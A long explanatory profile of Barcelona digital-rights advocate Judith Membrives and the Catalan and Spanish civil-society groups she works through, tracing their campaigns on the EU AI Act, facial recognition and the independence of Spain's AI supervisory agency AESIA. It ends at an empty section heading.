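# Judith Membrives on algorithmic rights and AI regulation in Spain

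## Who is Judith Membrives, and which organisations does she work through?

Judith Membrives i Llorens is a digital-rights advocate in Barcelona who works on the social effects of artificial intelligence. She trained in communication, design and philosophy, taught and advised on user experience, and took a post on digitalisation at Lafede.cat, a Catalan federation of organisations working for global justice. She also belongs to Algorights, a collaborative network that promotes civil participation in AI and human rights issues. She is linked to the Spanish civil-society coalition IA Ciudadana through Lafede.cat, which has coordinated it.

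These groups have campaigned on the European Union's AI Act, biometric surveillance, Spain's new AI supervisory agency and the algorithms that Spanish public bodies use. Membrives has made few statements of her own on these subjects. Most of the record consists of joint letters and declarations, and an organisation's signature on a text is poor evidence of what one staff member thinks about each clause.

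### From user experience to digital rights

Her background is in design. World IA Day's *Judith Membrives i Llorens*, an undated volunteer profile, gives her title as "UX Advisor and Lecturer" at UXLab Barcelona Activa and the UOC. IA stands for information architecture, which means organising websites and other information so that people can find their way around. UX is user experience, or what it is like to use a product or service. Barcelona Activa is the city's economic development agency, and the UOC is the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, an online university. Membrives was then guiding start-ups on technology and service design, and her mantra was "Ask all the questions". Her interests already included artificial intelligence and design that takes gender and diversity into account.

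A fuller biography appears in the speaker list for *AI, Rights and Democracy*, a series of talks at Canòdrom, a Barcelona centre for digital and democratic innovation. The entry gives only her first name, but its degrees match those in other accounts of her. She completed three years of a philosophy degree, graduated in communication, specialising in user-experience research and multimedia design, and holds a master's in contemporary philosophy, specialising in technoscientific studies. At the time, she was teaching design and the philosophy of technology at university alongside her digitalisation job, and preparing a doctorate on AI. She had worked in technology consulting and spent more than four years on independent research into power, technology and the stories people tell about technology. The biography also mentions strong ties to grassroots hacktivist movements, which use technical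 skills for political ends, and to the associations of her town.

Canòdrom's *AI, Communication and Journalism*, an undated panel announcement, gives her job title at Lafede.cat as "tècnica de digitalització". The English version translates this as "digitization technician", but "digitalisation officer" is closer, because a *tècnica* in a Catalan association is a member of the professional staff. The staff chart in the federation's annual report, *Memòria 2023* (2025), lists her under digitalisation in a team of 13. AlgorithmWatch's article *What to expect from Europe’s first AI oversight agency* (February 2023) describes her more broadly as "a digital rights activist". The staff chart is the latest dated evidence of her post, and it is unclear whether she still holds it in late 2026.

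### The federation, the network and the coalition

Lafede.cat is the most established of the three organisations. According to its *Presentation*, it was formed in January 2013 through the merger of three Catalan federations, one for development organisations (founded in 1989), one for human rights (1994) and one for peace (1997). They already shared premises that Barcelona City Council provided, many associations belonged to more than one of them, and the cuts that followed the economic crisis hastened the merger. At the end of 2023, Lafede.cat had 128 member organisations, including 119 full members and nine observers. Among them are Amnesty International's Catalan branch, the Catalan Red Cross, Oxfam Intermón and the theatre association La Xixa.

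Technology is a small part of the organisation's work. Its mission is development cooperation, human rights and peace, and much of its work in 2023 concerned Gaza, migration policy and feminist cooperation. Only 17 of its 128 members subscribed to its working group on digitalisation and human rights, which they followed online.

Even so, Lafede.cat called 2023 "the year of AI". The federation joined the Catalan government's data ethics committee and the advisory council of the Catalan AI observatory. In March, at the United Nations Commission on the Status of Women in New York, it asked public authorities for feminist and decolonial digital policies. It took part in more than 15 talks, round tables and meetings on AI, and ran a laboratory on ethical digitalisation with 12 of its members. On the AI Act, it worked with European groups such as EDRi, Access Now and Amnesty Tech. Digitalisation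 was Membrives's field on the staff, so she may well have contributed to much of this. But these are the federation's activities and positions, written up in the first person plural in its annual report, and her share is hard to measure.

Algorights is a looser organisation. Canòdrom's *¿Cómo nos afecta la AI Act?*, the announcement of a public session on the European law, introduces Membrives and Anabel Arias as members of the network. The sources don't establish who founded Algorights or when, or whether Membrives was a co-founder or joined later. It was active by the end of May 2022. That month, according to Xarxa Punt TIC's *Towards open and inclusive artificial intelligence*, Algorights and Lafede.cat held a conference called DAR (democracy, algorithms and resistances) at the Canòdrom with AlgoRace, a project on racism in AI. Lafede.cat organised a second edition in 2023, which closed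 with a document of proposals on "data justice" with a global perspective.

IA Ciudadana is a coalition of organisations, so people take part in it through the groups they belong to. In a declaration of October 2023, IA Ciudadana (2023) described itself as 16 social organisations that work to protect human rights where AI and automated decisions are used. Its stated aim is to give society more room to take part in regulating AI and governing algorithms. The declaration covers what the coalition wanted from the AI Act while governments were still negotiating the text, but it doesn't give a founding date or list the 16 members. Lafede.cat says it coordinated the coalition in 2023 and acted as its link to the European campaign. IA Ciudadana was still active in March 2025, when it proposed a compulsory national register of algorithms (La Marea, *Un registro de algoritmos, el primer paso para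 una IA transparente*, 2025).

The overlap between these circles is clearest in a public letter of September 2022, Fair Trials' *Civil society organizations claim our role to the Spanish Agency* (2022), which asked the government for a role in designing the AI supervisory agency. Seven groups drafted it, including Lafede.cat and Algorights. At least eleven of the organisations that then signed it also appear on Lafede.cat's 2023 membership list, among them the human rights centre Irídia and SOS Racisme Catalunya. Membrives therefore had ties to two of the seven drafters, but the letter names no individuals, so it doesn't show whether she helped write it. A demand that Lafede.cat, Algorights and a coalition all support has wide backing, but because the groups overlap, they aren't three independent sources.

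### "Technology is not objective"

Membrives gave the clearest account of her general outlook in an online talk on education, AI and human rights on 30 March 2023. She was speaking to the Punt TIC network, which connects local centres for digital access and training across Catalonia. Xarxa Punt TIC published a short summary that quotes her several times, in a rather clumsy English translation.

She began by defining AI as a set of technologies and research fields that aim to make machines that mimic human aspects, though she said there was no internationally agreed definition. She argued that because human beings make these systems, "there are power relations that cross these technologies". The databases the systems draw on also contain inequalities, she said, and a system that does not account for them may perpetuate or maximise them. She proposed that people control and supervise the most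 vulnerable points.

This can happen without anybody writing a prejudiced rule. In a hypothetical city, two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 households on benefits, and 2% of the claims in each district contain an error. Inspectors have long expected more trouble in South, so they have checked 4,000 households there and 1,000 in North. They found 80 errors in South and 20 in North. Four-fifths of the errors in the city's database now come from South.

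The city then buys a program to plan its next 5,000 inspections. If the program divides them in proportion to the errors on file, it assigns 4,000 to South and 1,000 to North. This continues the old pattern, which now seems more authoritative because a program calculated it. If the program instead assigns every inspection to the district with the most errors on file, the imbalance grows. Inspectors find about 100 more errors in South and none in North, because nobody looked there. The file then lists about 180 errors in South and 20 in North, even though households in the two districts behave in exactly the same way.

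Supervision could catch this. Dividing the errors by the number of checks gives 2% for both districts, so the supposed difference disappears. An engineer could fairly say that a program using a better statistic would fix the error in this example, without any talk of power. But the file looked as it did because of where officials had chosen to look, which the program could not have determined, so somebody had to think of asking.

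The example also shows a gap in the remedy. People produced the skewed file, so putting a person in charge of the program guarantees little. The supervisor needs to see the data, understand how the city collected it and have the power to change the result. In the published summary, Membrives does not discuss who should supervise the program or with what powers. The organisations she works through have written much more about that in their own texts.

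### Talks, a report and the AI Act

Much of Membrives's visible work is public education of this kind. At Canòdrom's session on AI and journalism, she sat on a panel with the journalists Enric Borràs of *Ara* and Carles Planas Bou, who covers technology for *El Periódico*, and with Patricia Ventura, a consultant whose doctorate dealt with the ethics of AI in communication. Canòdrom asked the panel how to distinguish tools that help journalists from tools that replace them, and what happens to journalism when newsrooms rely on technology from corporations that disregard privacy. The announcement does not include her answers.

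Membrives was also one of 11 reviewers of a larger publication, *Los engranajes de la máquina* ("The gears of the machine"; Abrougui, Chander and colleagues, 2024). She is not among its authors, who are 11 people and one collective. *Los engranajes de la máquina* examines how AI affects inequality, with chapters on subjects such as the environment, gig work, race, elections and welfare benefits. Barcelona City Council's global justice department published the volume and Oxfam Intermón curated it.

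In the introduction, the communication researcher Sara Suárez-Gonzalo answers the common remark that AI "has come to stay" by objecting that somebody brought it. She argues that a few large companies control the training data, the technical standards that let systems work together and the physical infrastructure, so they largely decide what AI is for and who has access to it. In a society that is already unequal, she argues, the technology then tends to deepen the imbalance. This is close to Membrives's brief remark about power relations to the Punt TIC network, and it adds an economic explanation. But the argument is Suárez-Gonzalo's, and reviewing the text does not mean that Membrives endorses it. The book carries a notice that the chapters by Abrougui and colleagues need not reflect the views of the other experts who took part or of the institutions behind it.

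Membrives's teaching came closest to the campaigns in the session on the AI Act that she led with Arias. Canòdrom, Algorights and the Decidim Association organised it. Membrives and Arias, both members of Algorights, presented the legal background, and then a panel of technology and policy specialists joined the debate. Canòdrom asked in everyday terms how the law protects people, whether it affects everyone equally, and whether people can feel safe under it.

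The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to people. It bans a few, such as "social scoring" that rates people on their behaviour and leads to unjustified treatment. It allows high-risk systems only under duties such as risk management and human oversight. Annex III of the Act lists uses that are in principle high-risk, including hiring, policing and access to benefits. A third group carries duties of openness, such as the duty of a company that runs a chatbot to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Most other uses, such as spam filters, face few or no new duties.

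If the hypothetical inspection program for checking benefit claims counts as high-risk, its maker has to manage the risk of skewed data and design the program so that people can oversee it. Otherwise, hardly any of those duties apply. IA Ciudadana pointed out during the negotiations that most of the law's obligations fall on high-risk systems, which is why the coalition cared so much about who decides which systems count as high-risk.

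The Act also obliges every member state to name its own supervisors to enforce it. Spain created the Agencia Española de Supervisión de Inteligencia Artificial (AESIA) before that obligation took effect. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2024) describes AESIA as the first AI supervisory authority in the EU.

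## What did her coalition want from the EU AI Act, and what did it get?

On 5 October 2023, IA Ciudadana published a declaration on what it wanted from the AI Act. Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU at the time, so Spanish officials were leading negotiations for the member states' governments in the final talks with the European Parliament. Negotiators reached a political deal that December.

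The demands are the coalition's. The text names no individuals, so it can't show which of them Membrives helped to write through Lafede.cat.

The coalition got part of what it wanted on bans and impact assessments, but it lost the argument it had made most sharply, over whether companies should judge the risk of their own products.

| What the coalition asked for | What the Act provided when adopted in 2024 | Outcome |
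|---|---|---|
| Public participation in AI policy, with open information about the supervisory bodies | An EU advisory forum that includes civil society, but no general duty on national supervisors to consult the public | Partly met |
| High-risk status for every system listed in Annex III, with no self-assessment by companies | Article 6(3) lets a company conclude that its system is exempt. Articles 6(4) and 49 oblige it to document that conclusion and register the system | Refused |
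| A fundamental-rights impact assessment before any high-risk system goes into use, with affected groups taking part and public results | Article 27 obliges public bodies and some private ones to make the assessment, but not to involve affected groups. Under Article 49, public bodies register a summary, which stays out of public view for policing and migration | Partly met |
| A ban on remote biometric identification in public space | Article 5 bans live use for policing, with three exceptions | Partly met |
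| A ban on profiling or risk assessment to predict crime | Article 5 bans predictions about a person that rest solely on profiling or personality traits | Partly met |
| A ban on profiling and assessment in migration | No general ban. Annex III lists several such uses as high-risk | Refused |
| A ban on emotion recognition | Article 5 bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Partly met |
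| A ban on AI that can manipulate people in vulnerable contexts | Article 5 bans manipulative techniques and the exploitation of age, disability or social and economic hardship, if they distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Met, above that threshold |

### The exemption from the high-risk list

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal classified every use listed in Annex III as high-risk. By autumn 2023, the draft let companies take their own products out of that category, which would free them from nearly all of the Act's duties. IA Ciudadana compared this to letting the wolf decide whether to look after the hens, and blamed large technology companies for the change.

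The exemption survived. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, an Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. It must also fit at least one of four descriptions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
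- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

Lawmakers justified the exemption in recital 53 of the Act's preamble on the grounds that some systems in sensitive fields do not materially influence decisions or do not substantially harm the interests the law protects. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of software that turns unstructured data into structured data. This is a fair reason for an exemption, but the coalition objected to who gets to apply it.

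In the hypothetical city that checks benefit claims, a company sells the benefits office a program that opens the files applicants upload, labels each one as a payslip, a lease or an identity document, and puts it in the right folder. An official then reads the whole application and decides. Annex III covers access to benefits, but this program performs a narrow procedural task and has no influence on who gets money. The company can conclude, without anybody's permission, that the program is exempt. It must write down its reasoning before it sells the program, enter the program in an EU database, and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask.

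A year later, the company adds a feature that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of a false claim, using age, address, job history and household. Officials open the high-scoring applications first. The program is now high-risk, because under Article 6(3) an Annex III system that profiles people always is. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or behaviour, and the fraud score does this. The company can't avoid the high-risk label by calling the scoring preparatory work, however little the official who decides each case relies on it.

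The profiling rule has a gap, though. The city's earlier inspection program divided checks between North and South according to past errors. It scored districts rather than people, so it may not count as profiling. Its maker could argue that the program did "preparatory work", even though it determined whose claims inspectors examined. The maker would still have to conclude that the program posed no significant risk, but the maker would be the first to judge this and would have an obvious interest in the answer.

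Supervisors can check such judgments afterwards. The European Commission had to give companies guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) came only in May. Freshfields reads them as leaving little room to avoid the rules by splitting up a product, because a component stays outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose. The document sorter might pass that test if the company sold it separately from the fraud score.

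### Impact assessments and bans

The coalition wanted an impact assessment for every high-risk system. Article 27 requires one only from some deployers, the organisations that use a system: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that scores benefit claimants must therefore assess the effect on their rights, but an ordinary private employer that uses software to rank job applicants need not. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong.

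The Act's preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups where appropriate, but Article 27 doesn't require it. A benefits office could therefore complete the form without speaking to any claimants, who are often the people who know how the system fails.

Campaigners could point to gains on bans. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the final Act contains more bans than the Commission first proposed, and credits organisations such as EDRi and Access Now with an important role in safeguarding rights. The Commission's draft already covered some forms of manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring and live biometric identification by police. The bans on certain crime predictions, on emotion recognition at work, and on indiscriminately collecting facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases came later. IA Ciudadana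 had not listed the facial image ban.

Several of these bans are narrow. Police may not use AI to predict that someone will commit a crime from their age, family and personality alone, but they may use it to support an officer's assessment of a person's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on verifiable facts linked to the crime. Emotion recognition remains lawful in many settings outside work and education, subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The coalition got almost nothing on migration. Authorities may use AI to assess whether a traveller poses a risk or to help examine an asylum claim, and the public cannot see these systems' entries in the EU database.

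### Live and after-the-fact facial recognition

IA Ciudadana's demand on biometrics covered all remote identification in public space, whether the images were live or recorded and whether police or private companies carried it out. The Act treats these cases differently, and those distinctions account for most of what the coalition failed to get. No statement by Membrives herself on facial recognition has been found.

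The legal scholar Ridaura Martínez, in *Facial Recognition as a Security Tool*, begins by distinguishing verification from identification. Verification compares a face with one stored template, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Identification compares a face with many others in a database to find out who the person is. The Act's restrictions on remote biometrics concern identification.

In live identification, cameras compare people's faces with a watch list as they walk past. The Act bans law enforcement from using it in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to search for missing people and particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* quotes the other two exceptions, which cover an imminent threat to life or a real threat of a terrorist attack, and the search for suspects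 in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police need an impact assessment and prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency they can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data. A member state that wants its police to use the exceptions must also pass legislation with detailed rules for requesting, granting and supervising authorisations.

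The Act permits after-the-fact identification, such as searching a database for a face recorded in a robbery video, as a high-risk use. When police search for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26(10) requires authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. It exempts the first identification of a potential suspect from verifiable facts directly linked to the offence, which may well cover the robbery example. Police may not run untargeted searches, with no link to a crime, a criminal case, a threat of crime or a missing person.

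The security case for facial recognition rests on its results. Ridaura Martínez reports that INTERPOL's system has helped identify nearly 1,500 terrorists, criminals, fugitives and missing people since late 2016, and that people in Ukraine have used the technology to detect saboteurs, identify the dead and reunite families. These are serious benefits, but INTERPOL's system searches a database for matches to images that police submit, so its figures are much stronger evidence for after-the-fact searches than for scanning crowds.

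The first argument against facial recognition in public spaces is that people haven't consented to it, as they usually have when they use their face to open a bank account. Cameras in a square scan everyone who crosses it to find a few people. Ridaura Martínez also describes a chilling effect on protest. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that police use of facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful demonstrator was incompatible with the values of a democratic society.

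Errors are another problem, because the software gives only the probability of a match. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station and five of them are on a watch list. The system finds four of the five and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. Police get about 104 alerts, 100 of them for innocent people. If the software becomes ten times better at avoiding false matches, they get about 14 alerts, and ten are still wrong. A search of a large police database can go wrong in the same way, so officers have to treat any match as a lead to check. According to Ridaura Martínez, they have sometimes failed to do this, and most of the people they wrongly arrested were Black or women.

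Better software would weaken this objection, but it wouldn't resolve the concerns about consent or protest. A perfectly accurate system would identify every demonstrator. That is the best argument for the complete ban IA Ciudadana wanted, at least for live use. It is less decisive for a search that starts from one image of one crime, where the main questions are whose faces the database holds and who checks the result.

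### Facial recognition in Spain

Spanish police already make after-the-fact searches with ABIS, an automatic biometric identification system that determines within seconds whether an image shows somebody in police records. Ridaura Martínez considers its risks more limited than those of live surveillance, because officers use it after an offence. But she finds gaps in the rules on how officers obtain the images, manage the databases and keep the data under Organic Law 7/2021, the Spanish law on police data. She also finds the law inadequate for live surveillance.

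Miralles, Campisi and Díaz (2021), in *Vigilancia masiva y control de la disidencia europea*, describe a government resolution of July 2020 that already allowed police to install facial recognition at the entrances to mass events, to alert officers to people with cases pending in court. They also report that the defence company Thales supplied facial recognition to Madrid airport. If an airport system only checks passengers against their own documents, it performs verification, which the coalition's demand would not have covered.

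The supermarket chain Mercadona also tried using the technology to detect people whom courts had barred from its shops, and in 2021 the AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, fined it about €2.5 million. The AI Act's ban on live identification covers only law enforcement, so data protection law remains the main limit on its use in shops and stadiums.

The AI bill would add Spanish penalties for police misuse. The *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026), the version that the government sent to Congress, makes it a serious infringement to identify people live without authorisation, except in a justified emergency. It is also a serious infringement if police exceed the limits of an authorisation, miss the 24-hour deadline or keep data after a refusal. Failing to request authorisation for an after-the-fact search is only a minor infringement.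 The maximum fine is €7.5 million for a serious infringement and €500,000 for a minor one or, for companies, a share of turnover if that is higher. Live use outside the Act's exceptions also counts as a prohibited practice, with a maximum fine of €35 million.

The police would not face these fines, however, because Article 39 of the bill rules out fines for public bodies. The supervisor would instead declare the infringement, issue a warning and order corrective measures, and individual officers might face disciplinary action. EU law lets member states make that choice, and one argument for it is that a fine on the police would only move public money around. But it leaves a warning as the main sanction against the institution most likely to use live identification.

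The supervisor would be the General Council of the Judiciary, the governing body of Spain's judges, which would also oversee crime-prediction systems. The AEPD would supervise most other biometric identification, including at borders. The bill doesn't settle who authorises live use. The government's presentation, La Moncloa's *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA* (2026), mentions a court order, but the bill only refers to the EU provision, which would also allow authorisation by an independent administrative authority. The bill also lacks the detailed rules that the Act requires of countries that want to use the exceptions. On a strict reading, it sets penalties for misusing a power that Spain would still have to create through other legislation.

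### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that came into force days before the deadline, on 27 July 2026. It delayed the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as radio equipment by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

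Lawmakers explained the delay in the preamble to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The technical standards companies need in order to comply were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for testing products, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when these tools were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes. That gives the public a firm deadline, although the standards may not be ready by then.

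The delay to the Act's high-risk duties matters most for the demands on which IA Ciudadana had made gains. A city that scores benefit claimants would have needed an impact assessment from August 2026 and now has until December 2027. The authorisation rule for after-the-fact facial recognition is also a high-risk duty, so it is postponed too, but the ban on live use stays in force.

Civil-society groups had opposed the plan from the start. In November 2025, more than 100 organisations, including EDRi, signed an open letter calling the Commission's wider Omnibus plans, which also covered data protection, a rollback of digital rights. One of their concerns was the Commission's proposal to abolish the registration of exempted systems, which would let a company take its product off the high-risk list without the public knowing. The law adopted in June 2026 changed the registration requirement,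 according to Digital Policy Alert. Spain's AI bill, which the government introduced that same month, still treats failure to register an exempted system as a serious infringement.

The delay is hard to justify to someone whose claim a program wrongly flags in 2027. An office can describe who a scoring system might harm, and consult them, without waiting for a technical standard, though companies had a reasonable complaint about missing standards.

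The Omnibus also strengthened the Act in places. It lets more organisations process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and its preamble gives risk-scoring tools for public permits as an example. That could help an office find a biased system, but it would mean handling the data that privacy law protects most closely.

It also added two bans, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The coalition had demanded neither in 2023. The Spanish government presents both as its own initiative, but the penalty clause for prohibited practices in its AI bill, as introduced, lists only the original eight.

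## Can Spain's AI agency be independent and open to civil society?

Under its 2023 statute, AESIA manages its own affairs but answers to a government ministry. Civil-society groups can advise it, but the statute does not guarantee them a vote. Campaigners had asked for more than this before the agency existed.

The open letter of September 2022 called the planned agency "welcome news". Lafede.cat and Algorights drafted it with AlgoRace, Fundación Éticas, Komons and an observatory on work and algorithms, along with Civio, a foundation that has gone to court over the software behind a public subsidy. According to Statewatch's *Spain*, 60 organisations backed the letter. The signatories included European digital-rights groups such as EDRi and Panoptykon, as well as archivists, librarians, Barcelona taxi drivers, domestic workers and Catalan parents' associations.

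In the text that Fair Trials published, the signatories asked to help design the agency and set its aims. They wanted it to be independent, and open about its structure, membership and remit. They also wanted it to hold public and private bodies accountable for their algorithms' harmful or discriminatory effects, and to give the public tools for understanding those algorithms. They demanded formal channels of dialogue with the government. They didn't specify in the letter whether the agency should be independent of companies, the government or both.

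### Membrives's question about the staff

In February 2023, AlgorithmWatch reported that the government expected AESIA to have about 40 staff, all of them state officials with technical, administrative or legal backgrounds. Membrives pointed to the lack of people from the humanities or social sciences and asked, "how are you going to observe the social impact of AI systems?"

She didn't elaborate in the article, but an example shows how such a staff could miss a problem. Suppose an office uses a program to rank older people who apply for home care. Of 1,000 people who need it, 300 give up on the online form. An engineer can check that the program treats the other 700 consistently, and a lawyer can check that the office followed the rules. Neither check reveals the missing 300, because they aren't in the data. Somebody who interviewed older people in the area would soon hear about them.

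An agency of 40 people does need engineers who can read code and lawyers whose decisions courts will uphold. It could commission social research from a university, but somebody on the staff would have to see the need for it. The government also planned to automate much of the monitoring through a web tool that companies would use to assess themselves. Comments by Amparo Alonso Betanzos, an AI researcher on the government's advisory board, support Membrives's point. She told AlgorithmWatch that software could measure things such as the data and variables a system uses, but that the system's interaction with people was harder to assess.

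Carlos Ruiz de Toledo, a legal adviser to the secretary of state for digitalisation, Carme Artigas, didn't rule out bringing in outside professionals or collaborators. But he acknowledged it would be hard to justify including them in a public body of this kind.

The agency's funding was also uncertain. Early reports put it at 5 million euros. Ruiz de Toledo said his office wanted more but needed the finance ministry's approval, and that one option was to let AESIA keep the fines it imposed. This would have made the agency less dependent on ministers but given it a financial motive to impose fines.

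Civio objected instead to the government's contracting out much of the agency's design. Under a December 2022 tender, the winning company would define AESIA's internal processes and the professional profiles it needed, so an outside firm would help settle the matter Membrives had raised. Civio's co-director, David Cabo, warned that if the government put work out to tender instead of hiring civil servants, the knowledge would not stay in the agency.

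Cabo's remedy may not solve Membrives's problem. An agency staffed by career officials would keep what it learned, but it could still lack anyone trained to study social effects. Contractors and civil society also weren't entirely separate. OdiseIA, an association that signed the 2022 letter, had worked with the consultancy Deloitte on the government's compliance guides for companies.

### The talks and the missing observatory

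Artigas and her team met several representatives of the signatories within weeks of the letter. Participants told AlgorithmWatch that she had offered fine words but dismissed the idea of including them in the agency's design. Four months later, the government had not contacted them again.

By civil society's own account, the talks produced one promise. At meetings with IA Ciudadana in September 2022 and May 2023, Artigas's department undertook to develop OBISAL, an observatory of the social impact of algorithms, under AESIA and with direct, formal participation by civil society. This is compatible with the refusal that participants described, because a place in the observatory would not give them a say in how the government builds AESIA itself.

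The government had already promised an observatory in its 2020 national AI strategy, but by February 2023 nothing more was known about it. España Digital's *Observatory on the Social and Ethical Impact of Algorithms* lists the observatory, OBISAL, among the government's lines of action, which shows only that officials planned it. Civil-society groups were still asking the government to create it after the May 2023 meeting, and there is no sign that it ever opened.

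The government approved AESIA's statute three months after that meeting. *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023), published in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, does not include OBISAL among the agency's powers or departments. One department has "evaluation of social impact" in its name, but none of its four tasks involves finding out whom a system has harmed. The tasks are to encourage research that reflects industry's view of AI strategy, promote successful uses, help Spanish organisations work together, and track the development and adoption of the technology.

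Another department comes closer to what OBISAL was meant to do. It assesses the impact of algorithms that public bodies use in decisions, with attention to bias, transparency and accountability. For civil society, the statute provides for "listening frameworks" with associations and foundations that defend people against bias and rights violations. It doesn't specify how often AESIA must listen or whether it must respond.

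### Who controls AESIA?

The statute gives AESIA its own legal personality, its own assets and "autonomy in its management". It defines autonomy as the capacity to manage the means at the agency's disposal to reach agreed objectives. This kind of autonomy lets the agency organise its departments and sign contracts while the government decides its purpose and who runs it. Independence from the government would require more, above all a head whom ministers cannot instruct or easily remove.

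AESIA belongs to the digital ministry, and whoever is secretary of state for digitalisation and AI is automatically its president. The governing council has nine members: the president, the agency's director, four representatives of the digital ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert. The digital minister appoints all of them except the president. On paper, the president and the digital ministry's four representatives alone form a majority.

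According to ESMARTCITY, the first council included Nuria Oliver as its outside expert and Ruiz de Toledo, the adviser who had answered Membrives. Oliver is an engineer who directs a research foundation for responsible AI in Alicante. Artero Muñoz, Ruiz de Toledo Rodríguez and Mairal Medina (2023) describe Ruiz de Toledo as head of the AESIA project and the state secretariat's deputy director-general for grants.

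Spain already had another model in its data protection agency, the AEPD, whose guarantees come from the country's 2018 data protection law and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

| | AESIA | AEPD |
|---|---|---|
| Status | State agency under the digital ministry | Independent administrative authority |
| Leadership | The secretary of state presides, and a director runs the agency | A president runs the authority |
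| Appointment | The council appoints the director on the secretary of state's proposal | The government proposes the president, and a committee of Congress must ratify the choice |
| Removal | The statute sets no fixed term for the director, and the council can dismiss them on the secretary of state's proposal | The president serves five years, and the government can remove them early only on grounds listed in law |
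| Instructions | The director follows the ministry's guidelines | The president may not seek or take instructions from anybody |

The difference would matter most if AESIA had to act against the government. Its statute lets it supervise AI in public administration on its own initiative and issue binding reports on whether a system may continue. Suppose the digital ministry used a program to rank small firms applying for grants, and AESIA's inspectors found that it unfairly marked down rural firms. The director would have to stop a program run by the ministry that sets the agency's guidelines. The secretary of state could then propose the director's dismissal to a council on which the ministry has a majority. The director would know this before the inspection began, so the risk of dismissal could influence the inspection even if nobody made a threat.

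The statute also promises "technical independence", but bases it on the training, professionalism and individual responsibility of the staff. AESIA's *Memoria y Plan Inicial de Actuación* (2024) omits the word "technical" but keeps almost the same definition. Professional staff are a safeguard against a bad report, but they can't protect the director's job.

AESIA has few outside checks. A control commission monitors its finances and performance, but the governing council chooses the commission's three members from its own ranks, on the president's proposal. The agency sends its annual report to parliament through the ministry. The council can set up working groups of independent experts, but it decides what they study.

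The government also controls AESIA's funding. The council drafts the budget, but the ministry pays the agency's expenses until a law gives it its own budget. The digital and finance ministries jointly approve the four-year contract that governs the agency's activity and funding.

Independence from companies is a separate problem. The statute requires AESIA both to supervise the AI market and to stimulate it. The director approves annual prizes for organisations whose systems earn a quality seal, and runs the agency that would investigate those organisations if something went wrong.

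Keeping AESIA close to the ministry has some advantages. Ministers answer to parliament for what it does, and a new agency needs a sponsor to get staff and money. Much of its early work has also been guidance and supervised trials for companies, where a ministerial instruction does less damage. These arguments are much weaker when AESIA has to judge the government's own systems. The AI Act requires national supervisors to use their powers independently and impartially, and on paper AESIA's structure makes that harder than necessary.

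### AESIA in 2026

The agency opened later than planned. Artigas's team had hoped to have it running by autumn 2023, but it had no director until June 2024, according to Teinteresa's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). Casadomo (2025) reported that staff began working in its temporary offices in A Coruña in February 2025.

Ignasi Belda was the agency's director in January 2026, when he appeared in MAPFRE Global Risks' *Ignasi Belda, director of AESIA* (2026). Alberto Gago held the post by September. He argued in Economía Digital's *El director de la Aesia* (2026) that AI was not running wild but needed more transparency to create trust. The reason for the change of director is unclear, so it is not evidence of political pressure. The secretary of state, now María González Veracruz, still presides over the agency.

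AESIA's staff size in late 2026 and its total budget are also unclear. The agency has at least moved beyond the original plan to employ only officials. The statute allows it to hire on ordinary labour contracts, and AESIA's *Relación de personas aspirantes propuestos para excluir del proceso selectivo* (2026) traces one such competition back to March 2025. AESIA awarded the permanent posts in July 2026 (AESIA, 2026).

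This could allow AESIA to hire the kinds of people Membrives had in mind, though it is not known whether it has hired any. The statute also allows only civil servants to carry out work that involves public powers, which probably includes inspections and penalties. A sociologist on a labour contract could study a system's effects, but only a civil servant could use those powers to act on the findings.

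Outside contractors also remain important to AESIA. In August 2026, the cabinet changed the limits on AESIA's future spending so that the agency could sign agreements and contract services, according to Ministerio de Hacienda's *Autorizada la modificación de los límites de gasto* (2026). Buying services is normal for a public agency, and Cabo's warning applies only if those services include the core work of supervision. But the decision shows that AESIA, despite its autonomy in management, still needed the cabinet's permission to make these commitments.

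### The Laboratorio de Ideas

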